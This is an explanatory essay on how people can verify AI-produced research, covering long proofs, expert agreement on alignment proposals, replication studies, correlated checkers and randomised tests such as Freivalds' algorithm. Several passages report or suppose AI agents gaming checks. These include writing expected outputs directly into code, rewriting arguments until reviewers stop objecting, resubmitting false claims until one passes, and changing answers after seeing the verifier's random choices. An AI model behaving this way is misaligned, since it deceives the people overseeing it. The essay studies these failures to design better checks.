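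A large community could in principle divide 722 manuscripts among its members, but a single long proof is harder to divide because each part uses definitions and intermediate results from the others. A reviewer who approves pages 600 to 700 assumes that page 40 is right and that both passages use a term in the same sense. Errors in how the parts fit together are easy to miss when no one person has read both.

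Long papers are also harder for a lone reader to check reliably. Suppose a careful referee has a 1% chance on each page of accepting something they have not really understood. They would get through ten pages without a lapse 90% of the time, 100 pages 37% of the time, and 1,147 pages about one time in 100,000. Most lapses do no harm, because most pages are right, but the referee can't tell afterwards where the lapses were.

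This problem predates human-AI teams. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and a large body of computer calculations. After several years of work, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which was finished in 2014.

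Many manuscripts in the October release run to more than 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has a much longer one that it has not published. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, "exists" in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the proof has 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is letting a committee of five physicists decide what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. At five pages a day, a plausible pace for dense mathematics, one reader would need about 230 working days. Holding the proof back spares other mathematicians that work if the proof is wrong, but it also keeps the proof from the specialists most likely to find a mistake.

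Poorly written papers take more work to review than their page count suggests. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that a journal submission like it "would have gone straight into the bin". A referee who rejects a paper for this reason may well be rejecting a true theorem.

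When the same mathematician asked ChatGPT for its opinion, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. This verdict is hard to interpret because a reviewer that expects famous problems to stay open will reject correct and false proofs for the same reason. Only a specific faulty step would show a reader which kind of proof they have.

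Formalisation is the most promising way to deal with very long proofs, because a computer checks the last page as reliably as the first. But it doesn't replace reading the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, differs from the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

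### Questions with no agreed test

Mathematicians agree on what would make a proof wrong, however long it is, but other fields have no such agreement. Alignment research often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet, and nobody can check those forecasts now. It is also difficult to detect whether a model is being deceptive, because deception depends on what the model believes and intends.

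*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree about research proposals and whether AI models can match their judgement. The study started with 93 proposals that human researchers had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 turned these into questions that might have motivated them. Baig et al. filtered the questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

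Ten alignment researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see how reliable one researcher's preference was, Baig and colleagues compared it with the scores of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Before the discussions, these scores agreed with the researcher's choice between two proposals 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

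Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers agree on these 77% of the time. That figure describes the clearest cases, and agreement on a typical pair would be lower. It also measures agreement among experts rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded.

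Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading and a better literature search would fix these. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and another 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. More reading time would not settle these disagreements.

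More time might still have helped with the rest. The researchers had 90 minutes to review fifteen proposals before the discussions began, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, though a reviewer with hundreds of AI-written proposals may not have six minutes for each.

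The study then tested nineteen language models on the same 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60% may be partly luck, since the best of nineteen people tossing a coin for each pair would typically score close to that. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time.

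Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question shown with it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although they were among the leading models on tests of carrying out tasks independently. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could close the gap with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

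### When agents have a score to improve

Some alignment research does have an agreed test, because public benchmarks already measure failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten such failures. The agents proposed training methods and data, and they had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the trained model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures in small open models and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

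Someone reviewing this work can train a model with the method and run the benchmarks. They don't have to judge whether the method sounds promising, a task that most of the models in the TASTE study failed at. This supports Jan Leike's premise that checking alignment research can be much easier than doing it, at least for failures that can already be measured.

When a benchmark replaces the human reviewer, the agents' methods are selected for scoring well on it. A model could learn to avoid the kinds of deception in the test and still deceive in other ways. Requiring progress on several benchmarks makes this harder, because a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all of them. Even then, a lower deception score is only a computed result, and it is not enough to show that the model has become more honest.

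Many questions in the field have no benchmark, as Baig and colleagues note, citing *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute. On such questions, an AI agent's error may be harder to spot than the same error by a person. An agent can rewrite an argument until the reviewer stops objecting, as the mathematical agents of Zheng and colleagues sometimes did. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The ten researchers in the TASTE study noticed many of their misreadings only because a colleague had read the same proposal differently.

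## Independent replication by researchers without AI

When other researchers repeat a study and get the same result, the result becomes more credible. How much more depends on what they repeated and what they shared with the original team, which can now include a language model. This gives replication without AI a new purpose, because a researcher who doesn't use AI can't pick up a mistake from the model that helped produce the original result.

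### What each kind of check can show

Suppose an economist and an AI system analyse a survey of 2,000 families and conclude that a cash grant raised school attendance by four percentage points. A colleague can reproduce the result by rerunning the team's script on the same data, or replicate it by surveying different families.

A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction. If the script gives 0.4 instead of 4, someone has made a mistake. If a second survey finds no effect, both surveys may be right, because the grant may have worked in the first district and not in the second. The colleague could also reanalyse the original data in another reasonable way, for example by leaving out the richest families. This robustness check shows whether the conclusion depends on one choice of method.

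A direct laboratory test differs from a replication because there is no earlier measurement to repeat. For example, when an AI system designs a protein to bind to a virus, a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it binds. A positive result shows that this protein binds under those conditions, but not that it would work as a drug or that the system's next design will bind.

Researchers don't always use "replication" and "reproduction" in the same way. LMU Open Science Center's *Credible Research in the Social and Behavioral Sciences in Nature Collection 2026* (2026) reports that the proportion of "replicable" studies in a sample from political science and economics rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2023, as more journals required authors to publish their data and code. Data and code let other people rerun an analysis, so in the terms used here the improvement was in reproduction,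 and it doesn't show that new data would give the same answers.

### How often published findings hold up

The largest measurements of this kind come from SCORE, a programme funded from 2019 by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018 and ran different checks on samples of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

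| Check | Data | Analysis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | same | same | 74% of 143 papers matched at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness check | same | different but reasonable | 74% of reanalyses of 100 papers led to the original conclusion |
| Replication | new | designed to test the same claim | 49% of 164 papers replicated |

Reproduction depended heavily on what the original authors had shared. When both data and code were available, 91% of papers matched at least approximately, compared with only 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the data set from public sources. They couldn't try to reproduce most of the papers, because the data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600.

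Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and another 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Across thirteen ways of judging success, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

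These results don't show that half the papers were false. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and a sample of positive results includes some that look stronger than they are because of luck. Replications can also fail by bad luck, and no replication is exact. If a 2009 study of American voters used President Obama as an example, a team repeating it now has to decide whether to use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. When the results differ, people argue about whether the second study tested the same claim.

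These figures are a useful baseline for human-AI teams because the papers predate today's language models. A human-AI team whose social science findings replicated half the time would be doing about as well as earlier researchers, but it might produce false findings many times faster.

Replication is expensive, so the SCORE teams also tried to predict which claims would replicate. Groups of people were right 76% and 78% of the time under two procedures, but none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, said of the automated predictions, "We're not there yet" (New York Times, 2026). The measures of credibility were only weakly related to each other, so the researchers could not use one check in place of another.

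### A randomised trial with and without AI

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people check published work. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams and gave each team a social science paper with its data and code. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to follow ChatGPT's guidance and were not allowed to read the paper or look at the data and code themselves. Every team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and suggest two robustness checks.

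| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams with at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Most people reproduced the selected results, which is unsurprising because the organisers had already done so by changing little more than file paths. Finding errors was much harder. Each event included two papers with coding errors that the organisers had found earlier but not made public, and teams missed about 85% of these errors on average. A team could therefore confirm every number it was asked to check and still overlook that the authors had merged two data sets wrongly.

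Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect a paper's claims. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled researchers may have tried harder when they had no AI, and that teams with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. In focus groups held afterwards, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped things up, but on average they had been 11 minutes slower than the human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance.

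This evidence is limited because the trial used only twelve papers and the number of major errors found varied greatly between human-only teams. Those that used the statistics program Stata found the most. The difference in minor errors, which favoured the AI-assisted teams, could be due to chance.

The AI tools were also much weaker than current ones. Teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at events held from February to November 2024. AI-led participants described long rounds of debugging and a model that could not keep track of all the material. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do, and it can't be used to predict the performance of current agents, which work on code for hours by themselves. The finding that AI-assisted teams caught fewer major errors may be more lasting, because it could come from how people behave when they have help. But better models would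 also find more errors on their own, and the trial can't show which effect would be larger today.

### Agents that replicate research

Replication agents are AI agents that try to reproduce a paper's results. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained one called Faraday on 242 tasks from well-known machine learning papers and tested it on another 68 from papers on AI for science, as described in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and part of one graphics processor to write the code, run a smaller version of the experiment if necessary, and draw the missing figure. This is considerably harder than the AI-led teams' task in 2024, because those teams started with the original code.

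Faraday is a fairly small model that instructs a larger one, GPT-5.5, to write code. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the tasks from AI for science, a field it had not trained on. According to Falck and colleagues, it was also more likely to implement the mechanism a paper describes, while the other agents sometimes wrote the expected output directly into their code.

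GPT-5.5 scored the attempts using guides written by Claude Opus 4.7. To see whether people agreed with the scores, Falck and colleagues paid 20 researchers who had PhDs or were working toward them to rank the attempts, and collected 117 rankings. The researchers also preferred Faraday on attempts where GPT-5.5 had preferred it. However, GPT-5.5 also wrote much of Faraday's code, so when judging it could miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make when programming.

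These agents are getting better at repeating results that are probably right. Someone verifying a paper needs to know whether an agent would notice a wrong result, and this training may not teach it to. The judge scored five things, including how closely the new figure matched the published one and how well the replication supported the paper's claim. Training on such scores can reward an agent for adjusting its experiment until the results support the claim. A better test would include papers whose claims are known to fail and reward the agent for reporting the failure.

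Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose using agents to reproduce every quantitative paper when it is submitted. One agent would extract the results, another would run the code, a third would look for errors and a fourth would vary the analysis. The paper would receive green, amber or red badges. The pilot would cost $10 million over three years and cover 15,000 papers, or about $670 a paper. This is within the current range for human checkers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association. The savings would come once the system was built, but every paper would then go through the same checker.

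### What independence means

Two checkers are independent if learning that one missed an error doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors. If they are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 20%.

Most pairs of checkers are only partly independent. Suppose a paper has 100 errors, ten of which neither checker would ever notice. Each checker also misses one in nine of the other 90, so each misses 20 in all. If their misses among the 90 are independent, they both miss about one of them, and the pair misses about 11 errors in total. A third checker with the same blind spots would reduce this only to about ten, and further ones would barely reduce it. Three fully independent checkers, each missing 20 errors, would together miss fewer than one on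 average.

Two checkers who tend to miss different errors can together catch more than they would if their misses were statistically independent. For example, a programmer who reads the code and an economist who reads the argument might each miss 20% of errors but never the same one.

When checkers share blind spots, their lists of errors overlap more, which makes it look as if fewer errors remain. Comparing the lists is therefore an unreliable way to measure the checkers' independence. If two independent checkers each find 80 errors and 64 appear on both lists, the total is probably 80 × 80 / 64, or 100, which leaves four that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice. In the example with shared blind spots, each checker again finds 80, but about 71 appear on both lists. The formula now gives a total of 90, so the checkers would conclude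 that about one error remained, when there were really 11.

What a replication has to do differently from the original study depends on the error one is worried about. In the survey example, a second team that uses the same data will repeat any mistake the interviewers made. A team that collects new data but reuses the same script will repeat its bugs, and a team that writes its own script may still rely on the same faulty software library. If the same people do the work twice, they can misread the questionnaire in the same way both times. Researchers who know which number to expect also tend to stop looking for bugs when they get it, so it helps to hide the original result until they have finished, as Falck and colleagues did with their agents.

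When two teams use the same AI model, the overlap is harder to notice than when they use the same data. The teams may have no members in common, collect separate data and write separate scripts, and still have asked the same AI system how to handle missing answers. Switching to another company's model might not make the teams independent, because models train on much of the same text. A researcher who works without AI removes this connection, unless they learned the method from an AI system's explanation. For the same reason, people check formal proofs with a second, separately written program.

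When a replication uses different people, samples and methods from the original study, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not where. The New York Times describes a camp at Monte Verde in Chile that archaeologists dated to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years after its discovery, an independent team concluded that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, and the original researchers dispute this. Reproducing the original analysis first, and then changing the data or the method separately, usually takes less work.

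Even independent checks can miss most errors if each check is weak. If the teams in the 2024 trial had been fully independent and each had missed 85% of the errors, two teams together would still have missed about 72%.

### The enzyme that two groups found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with DNA repeats similar to those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). About 950 agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating pattern beside the gene for one of these enzymes. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the enzyme itself was already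 known, but the surrounding system, including the repeats and an additional protein, was new.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding" (Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had put drafts of his dissertation into Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He says the model may have been trained on his material, but he thinks it more likely that experts guided the search more than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

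Press coverage has mostly treated this as a dispute about credit. It also matters for verification, because if two groups really found the same thing separately, each has confirmed the other's result.

Agreement between two results supports a finding to the extent that the agreement would be unlikely if the finding were wrong. Suppose two people add up the same long column of figures and both get 48,317. There are many possible wrong totals, so two people who make separate mistakes will hardly ever reach the same one. But they could agree on a wrong total if one copied from the other, or if both misread the same smudged digit.

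Mestre's drafts raise the possibility of copying. If they influenced the model, Claude's result adds nothing to the Copenhagen one. This wouldn't weaken the Copenhagen result, which Mestre dates to 2022, before he began using Anthropic's models. If experts steered the agents instead, Anthropic's claim of autonomous discovery would be weaker, but the two results could still confirm each other, provided the experts didn't know about the Copenhagen work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that the model found the system itself. In their transcripts, Claude reads the DNA directly and recognises the repeats as unusual. They trace this recognition to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA in general.

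According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of reporting by The New York Times, Mestre says that his group identified the system's RNA molecules in data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic's agents found. Any error in that experiment would affect both groups' results.

The agreement between the two groups therefore supports some parts of the claim more than others. It hardly matters for whether the repeats exist, because anyone with the DNA sequences can check that. It gives some support to the claim that the repeats produce separate RNA molecules during infection, since both groups read the data the same way, but only a new experiment would test the data. The agreement isn't evidence about what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results so far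 don't demonstrate gene editing.

It will probably become harder to judge whether a result was replicated independently. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that research groups often converge on the same result. But when many groups put their unpublished work into the same few AI systems, outsiders can't easily tell whether two groups converged or one group's work leaked to the other through an AI system. They have to rely on what the AI companies report about their training data. Publishing the work early wouldn't solve this, because AI agents also search the literature. A group that wants its result to count as independent could keep a dated record of its findings and the AI systems it used.

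### Testing the claim itself

The origin of an idea matters much less when the idea can be tested directly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported another finding, about vaults, hollow particles of unknown purpose in the cells of animals and plants. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) describes how Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and helped choose 44 genes from bacteria, related microbes and viruses. Researchers put these genes into *E. coli* and could purify the proteins from 15 of them. Seven of these proteins formed vault-like structures visible under an electron microscope.

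Mestre said he had been working on similar proteins, again with Claude, and found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence. This time the dispute affects who gets credit but has little bearing on whether the proteins assemble, because the microscope images are evidence of that regardless of where the idea came from. The evolutionary biochemist Edward Marcotte considered the experiments more significant than the list of candidates, since earlier research had already pointed to similar sequences.

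A reliable test also makes a high failure rate acceptable. In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on its GPT-6.2 model's designs bound to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That is enough to be useful because a laboratory can tell which proteins bind and discard the rest.

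Success rates can also vary widely depending on what people count. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. That figure counts targets, not designs, so it doesn't show that Claude's designs were better than OpenAI's. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 per target would yield at least one binder for about 90% of targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested Claude's proteins, which removes one reason for doubt because the designers did not judge their own work.

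Laboratory tests can mislead when software interprets the results. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software decided from X-ray patterns whether the product was the intended one.

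In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis often fitted the patterns badly. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had assumed a separate position for each element. Ceder acknowledged that people could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The robots had made real powders, but it took specialists who could read the patterns without the software to question what those powders were.

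### Who will still be able to check without AI

Replication without AI requires people who can do the work without it, and AI may reduce their number. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025), a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% during the three months after.

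This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. For example, doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have growths. Still, a six-point drop among experts within months is worrying. If people who check research lost skill in a similar way, they might not notice, because their results with AI might stay the same or improve.

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a verifier most needs. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. Both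 studies measured skills over a short period, and neither involved people who check research for a living.

Laboratory skills may be safer for now, because AI can't yet do most of the handwork. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. The skills most at risk are reading code, analysing data and following an argument, which people can already hand over completely to AI.

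Few researchers have a reason to keep practising the skills needed to replicate work without AI. The participants in the 2024 trial received co-authorship and no money. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell failed to match the results of an earlier study, and a journal rejected her paper because it wasn't novel enough, according to The New York Times. The US National Institutes of Health plans to give grants for replications and to start a journal for them. Jeremy Berg, who once led one of its institutes, doubts this will be enough, because having more places to publish replications won't by itself persuade universities to count them in hiring and promotion.

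## Checks with a known error rate

For some claims, mainly in mathematics and computing, a verifier can run a short test that relies on random choices and has a proven limit on how often it accepts a false claim. The limit holds no matter who produced the claim, so people can use such a test to check the work of an AI system far more capable than they are. Replicating a study, by contrast, takes weeks of scarce expert time, and nobody can say beforehand how likely a replication is to miss a particular mistake.

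### Freivalds' test

Suppose an AI system multiplies two square matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and reports C as their product. To compute each entry of the product, the ordinary method multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds the results. For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a way to check the answer without repeating the work.

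The verifier tosses a coin for each column and writes down a list r of 1s for heads and 0s for tails. Multiplying a matrix by r means adding up the columns whose entry in r is 1. The verifier multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and separately C by r. If C is the true product, the two final lists agree for every r, so if they differ, C is wrong.

For example, let the rows of A be (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the rows of B (1, 4) and (2, 0). The rows of the true product are (4, 8) and (7, 4). Suppose the AI system reports (4, 8) and (7, 5), with one entry wrong. Two coins can fall in four ways:

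| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 7) | (4, 7) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (8, 4) | (8, 5) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (12, 11) | (12, 12) | fail |

This wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry d. If the verifier tosses the coin for that entry's column last, the other coins have already fixed the rest of the sum along its row at some number s. The last coin makes the total either s or s + d, and at most one of these is zero. The test can pass only if the total is zero, so it passes with probability at most 1/2. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) reaches the same bound by treating r as a random selection of columns.

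Repeating the test with new coin flips multiplies the probabilities, so a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A correct product always passes. Computer scientists call this amplification. Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list (*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, 2017). For the 1,000-row matrices, that is about three million multiplications per round, so 20 rounds take 6% of the original billion.

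The verifier can save rounds by drawing the entries of r from more than two values. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language model computations that are run elsewhere, uses arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers that one can add, multiply and divide. A wrong product then passes one round with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. With a million elements, one round is about as strong as 20 rounds with two values. *Maverick* also notes that the test saves nothing for a matrix multiplied by a single list, because preparing the test takes as much work as the multiplication. A verifier who multiplies the same matrix by many lists can reuse the preparation, but then has to keep r secret.

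### What the guarantee depends on

The bound of one in a million assumes that the AI system reported C before the verifier tossed the coins. If the system saw r = (1, 0) and could still change its answer, it could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass. The same problem arises when someone questions a step in an argument and the author replies that they meant something slightly different, so a revised claim needs a new check from the beginning.

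The prover must also be unable to predict the random choices. An older method, the Huang–Abraham scheme, compares fixed row and column totals. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* notes that infinitely many wrong products satisfy these totals. In the example, the rows (5, 7) and (6, 5) have the same totals as the true product, although all four entries are wrong. Faulty hardware would rarely produce this pattern by accident, but a system that revises its answer until it passes could well arrive at it. The verifier should therefore generate the random numbers without the AI system's help, after receiving the claim.

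The limit on how often a false claim passes one check has to come from the structure of the problem, so a referee's track record doesn't provide one. For matrices, the limit follows from algebra and holds for every possible wrong answer.

Finally, the verifier needs to decide beforehand when to accept a claim and when to stop reviewing. Otherwise an AI system can resubmit a false claim until one version passes, as it can with a human reviewer. A verifier who expects up to 20 versions can lower the allowed chance of accepting a false claim from 1% to 0.05% per review, which keeps the total chance below 1%. With Freivalds' test, this takes 11 rounds per version instead of seven.

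### Asking questions with a secret coin

In Freivalds' test, the verifier works alone once it has the answer. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions, which makes it possible to check some claims that have no known short certificate.

Suppose two diagrams show who is friends with whom in two offices, with the names removed, and someone claims that the two networks have different structures. If the structures were the same, a list matching each person in one office to a person in the other would prove it. Nobody knows a short proof that works in general when the structures differ. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* describes how a verifier can test the claim by questioning a prover. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks the prover which one it was. A capable prover can always tell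 if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled diagram could have come from either. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is about one in a million, provided the prover never sees the coin tosses.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these questions, such as whether it is impossible to fit 400 talks into nine rooms, may have no short certificate. The verifier needs only a modest amount of computing, but the honest prover may need an enormous amount.

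Current AI agents often fail as provers in interactive proofs, even when the claim is true. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* tested agents on 40 tasks that required several rounds of conversation with a verifying program. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra about nine. In the run examined, 44% of Sol's failures involved mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools. In eight tasks, Sol found the right method but still failed. A failed interactive proof is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false.

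### When a spot check misses the error

Half of all possible Freivalds tests detect a single wrong entry in a matrix product, but in many other claims an error can be detected only where it occurs. If a derivation of 1,000 steps contains one bad step, a verifier who reads randomly chosen steps has to read 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If 100 of the steps are bad, 29 random checks are enough, because the probability that all 29 miss is 0.9²⁹, just under 5%.

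The number of random checks needed to find at least one error with 95% probability is about three divided by the proportion of errors. Suppose an AI system has labelled 100,000 medical records, and a person finds no mistake in 299 records drawn at random. If 1% or more of the labels were wrong, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The result would be almost the same for ten million records. Spot checks therefore suit claims that can tolerate some mistakes, unlike a mathematical derivation, in which one false step can invalidate the conclusion.

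Revision makes spot checks less reliable. An AI system that rewrites a derivation until reviewers stop objecting may leave only the one gap it can't repair. The derivation is then much more likely to pass a spot check, even though its conclusion is still unsupported.

### Spreading an error through the whole proof

Around 1990, computer scientists found a way to rewrite a proof so that a single error would show up almost everywhere. They borrowed the idea from error-correcting codes, which can recover damaged data.

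A straight line extends the list 3, 5 to 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, which differs from the first extended list everywhere except the first place. Longer lists need curves instead of lines. A polynomial of degree at most 999 can pass through any 1,000 values, and two different polynomials of this kind agree in at most 999 places. If two lists of 1,000 numbers differ in one entry, and someone extends each to a million entries in this way, the extended lists differ in more than 99.9% of places, so comparing them at one random place will nearly always reveal the difference.

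In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes out the steps as a longer list of values that fit a polynomial, and the rules of logic become equations between the entries. The verifier reads a few random places and tests whether the entries there fit a polynomial and satisfy the equations. If the proof is faulty, extending it correctly breaks the equations in many places, and altering entries to satisfy the equations produces a list that doesn't fit a polynomial.

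Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, proved that a computer can convert any formal proof, without making it much longer, into a form that can be checked in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its length. Logarithms grow very slowly, and they note that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. The same method applies to long computations, where repeating the work would also repeat any systematic fault in the software. They concluded that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers" even if the supercomputers run unreliable software on untested hardware. People who check the work of an AI system they don't understand are in the same position, because only the small checker has to be trustworthy.

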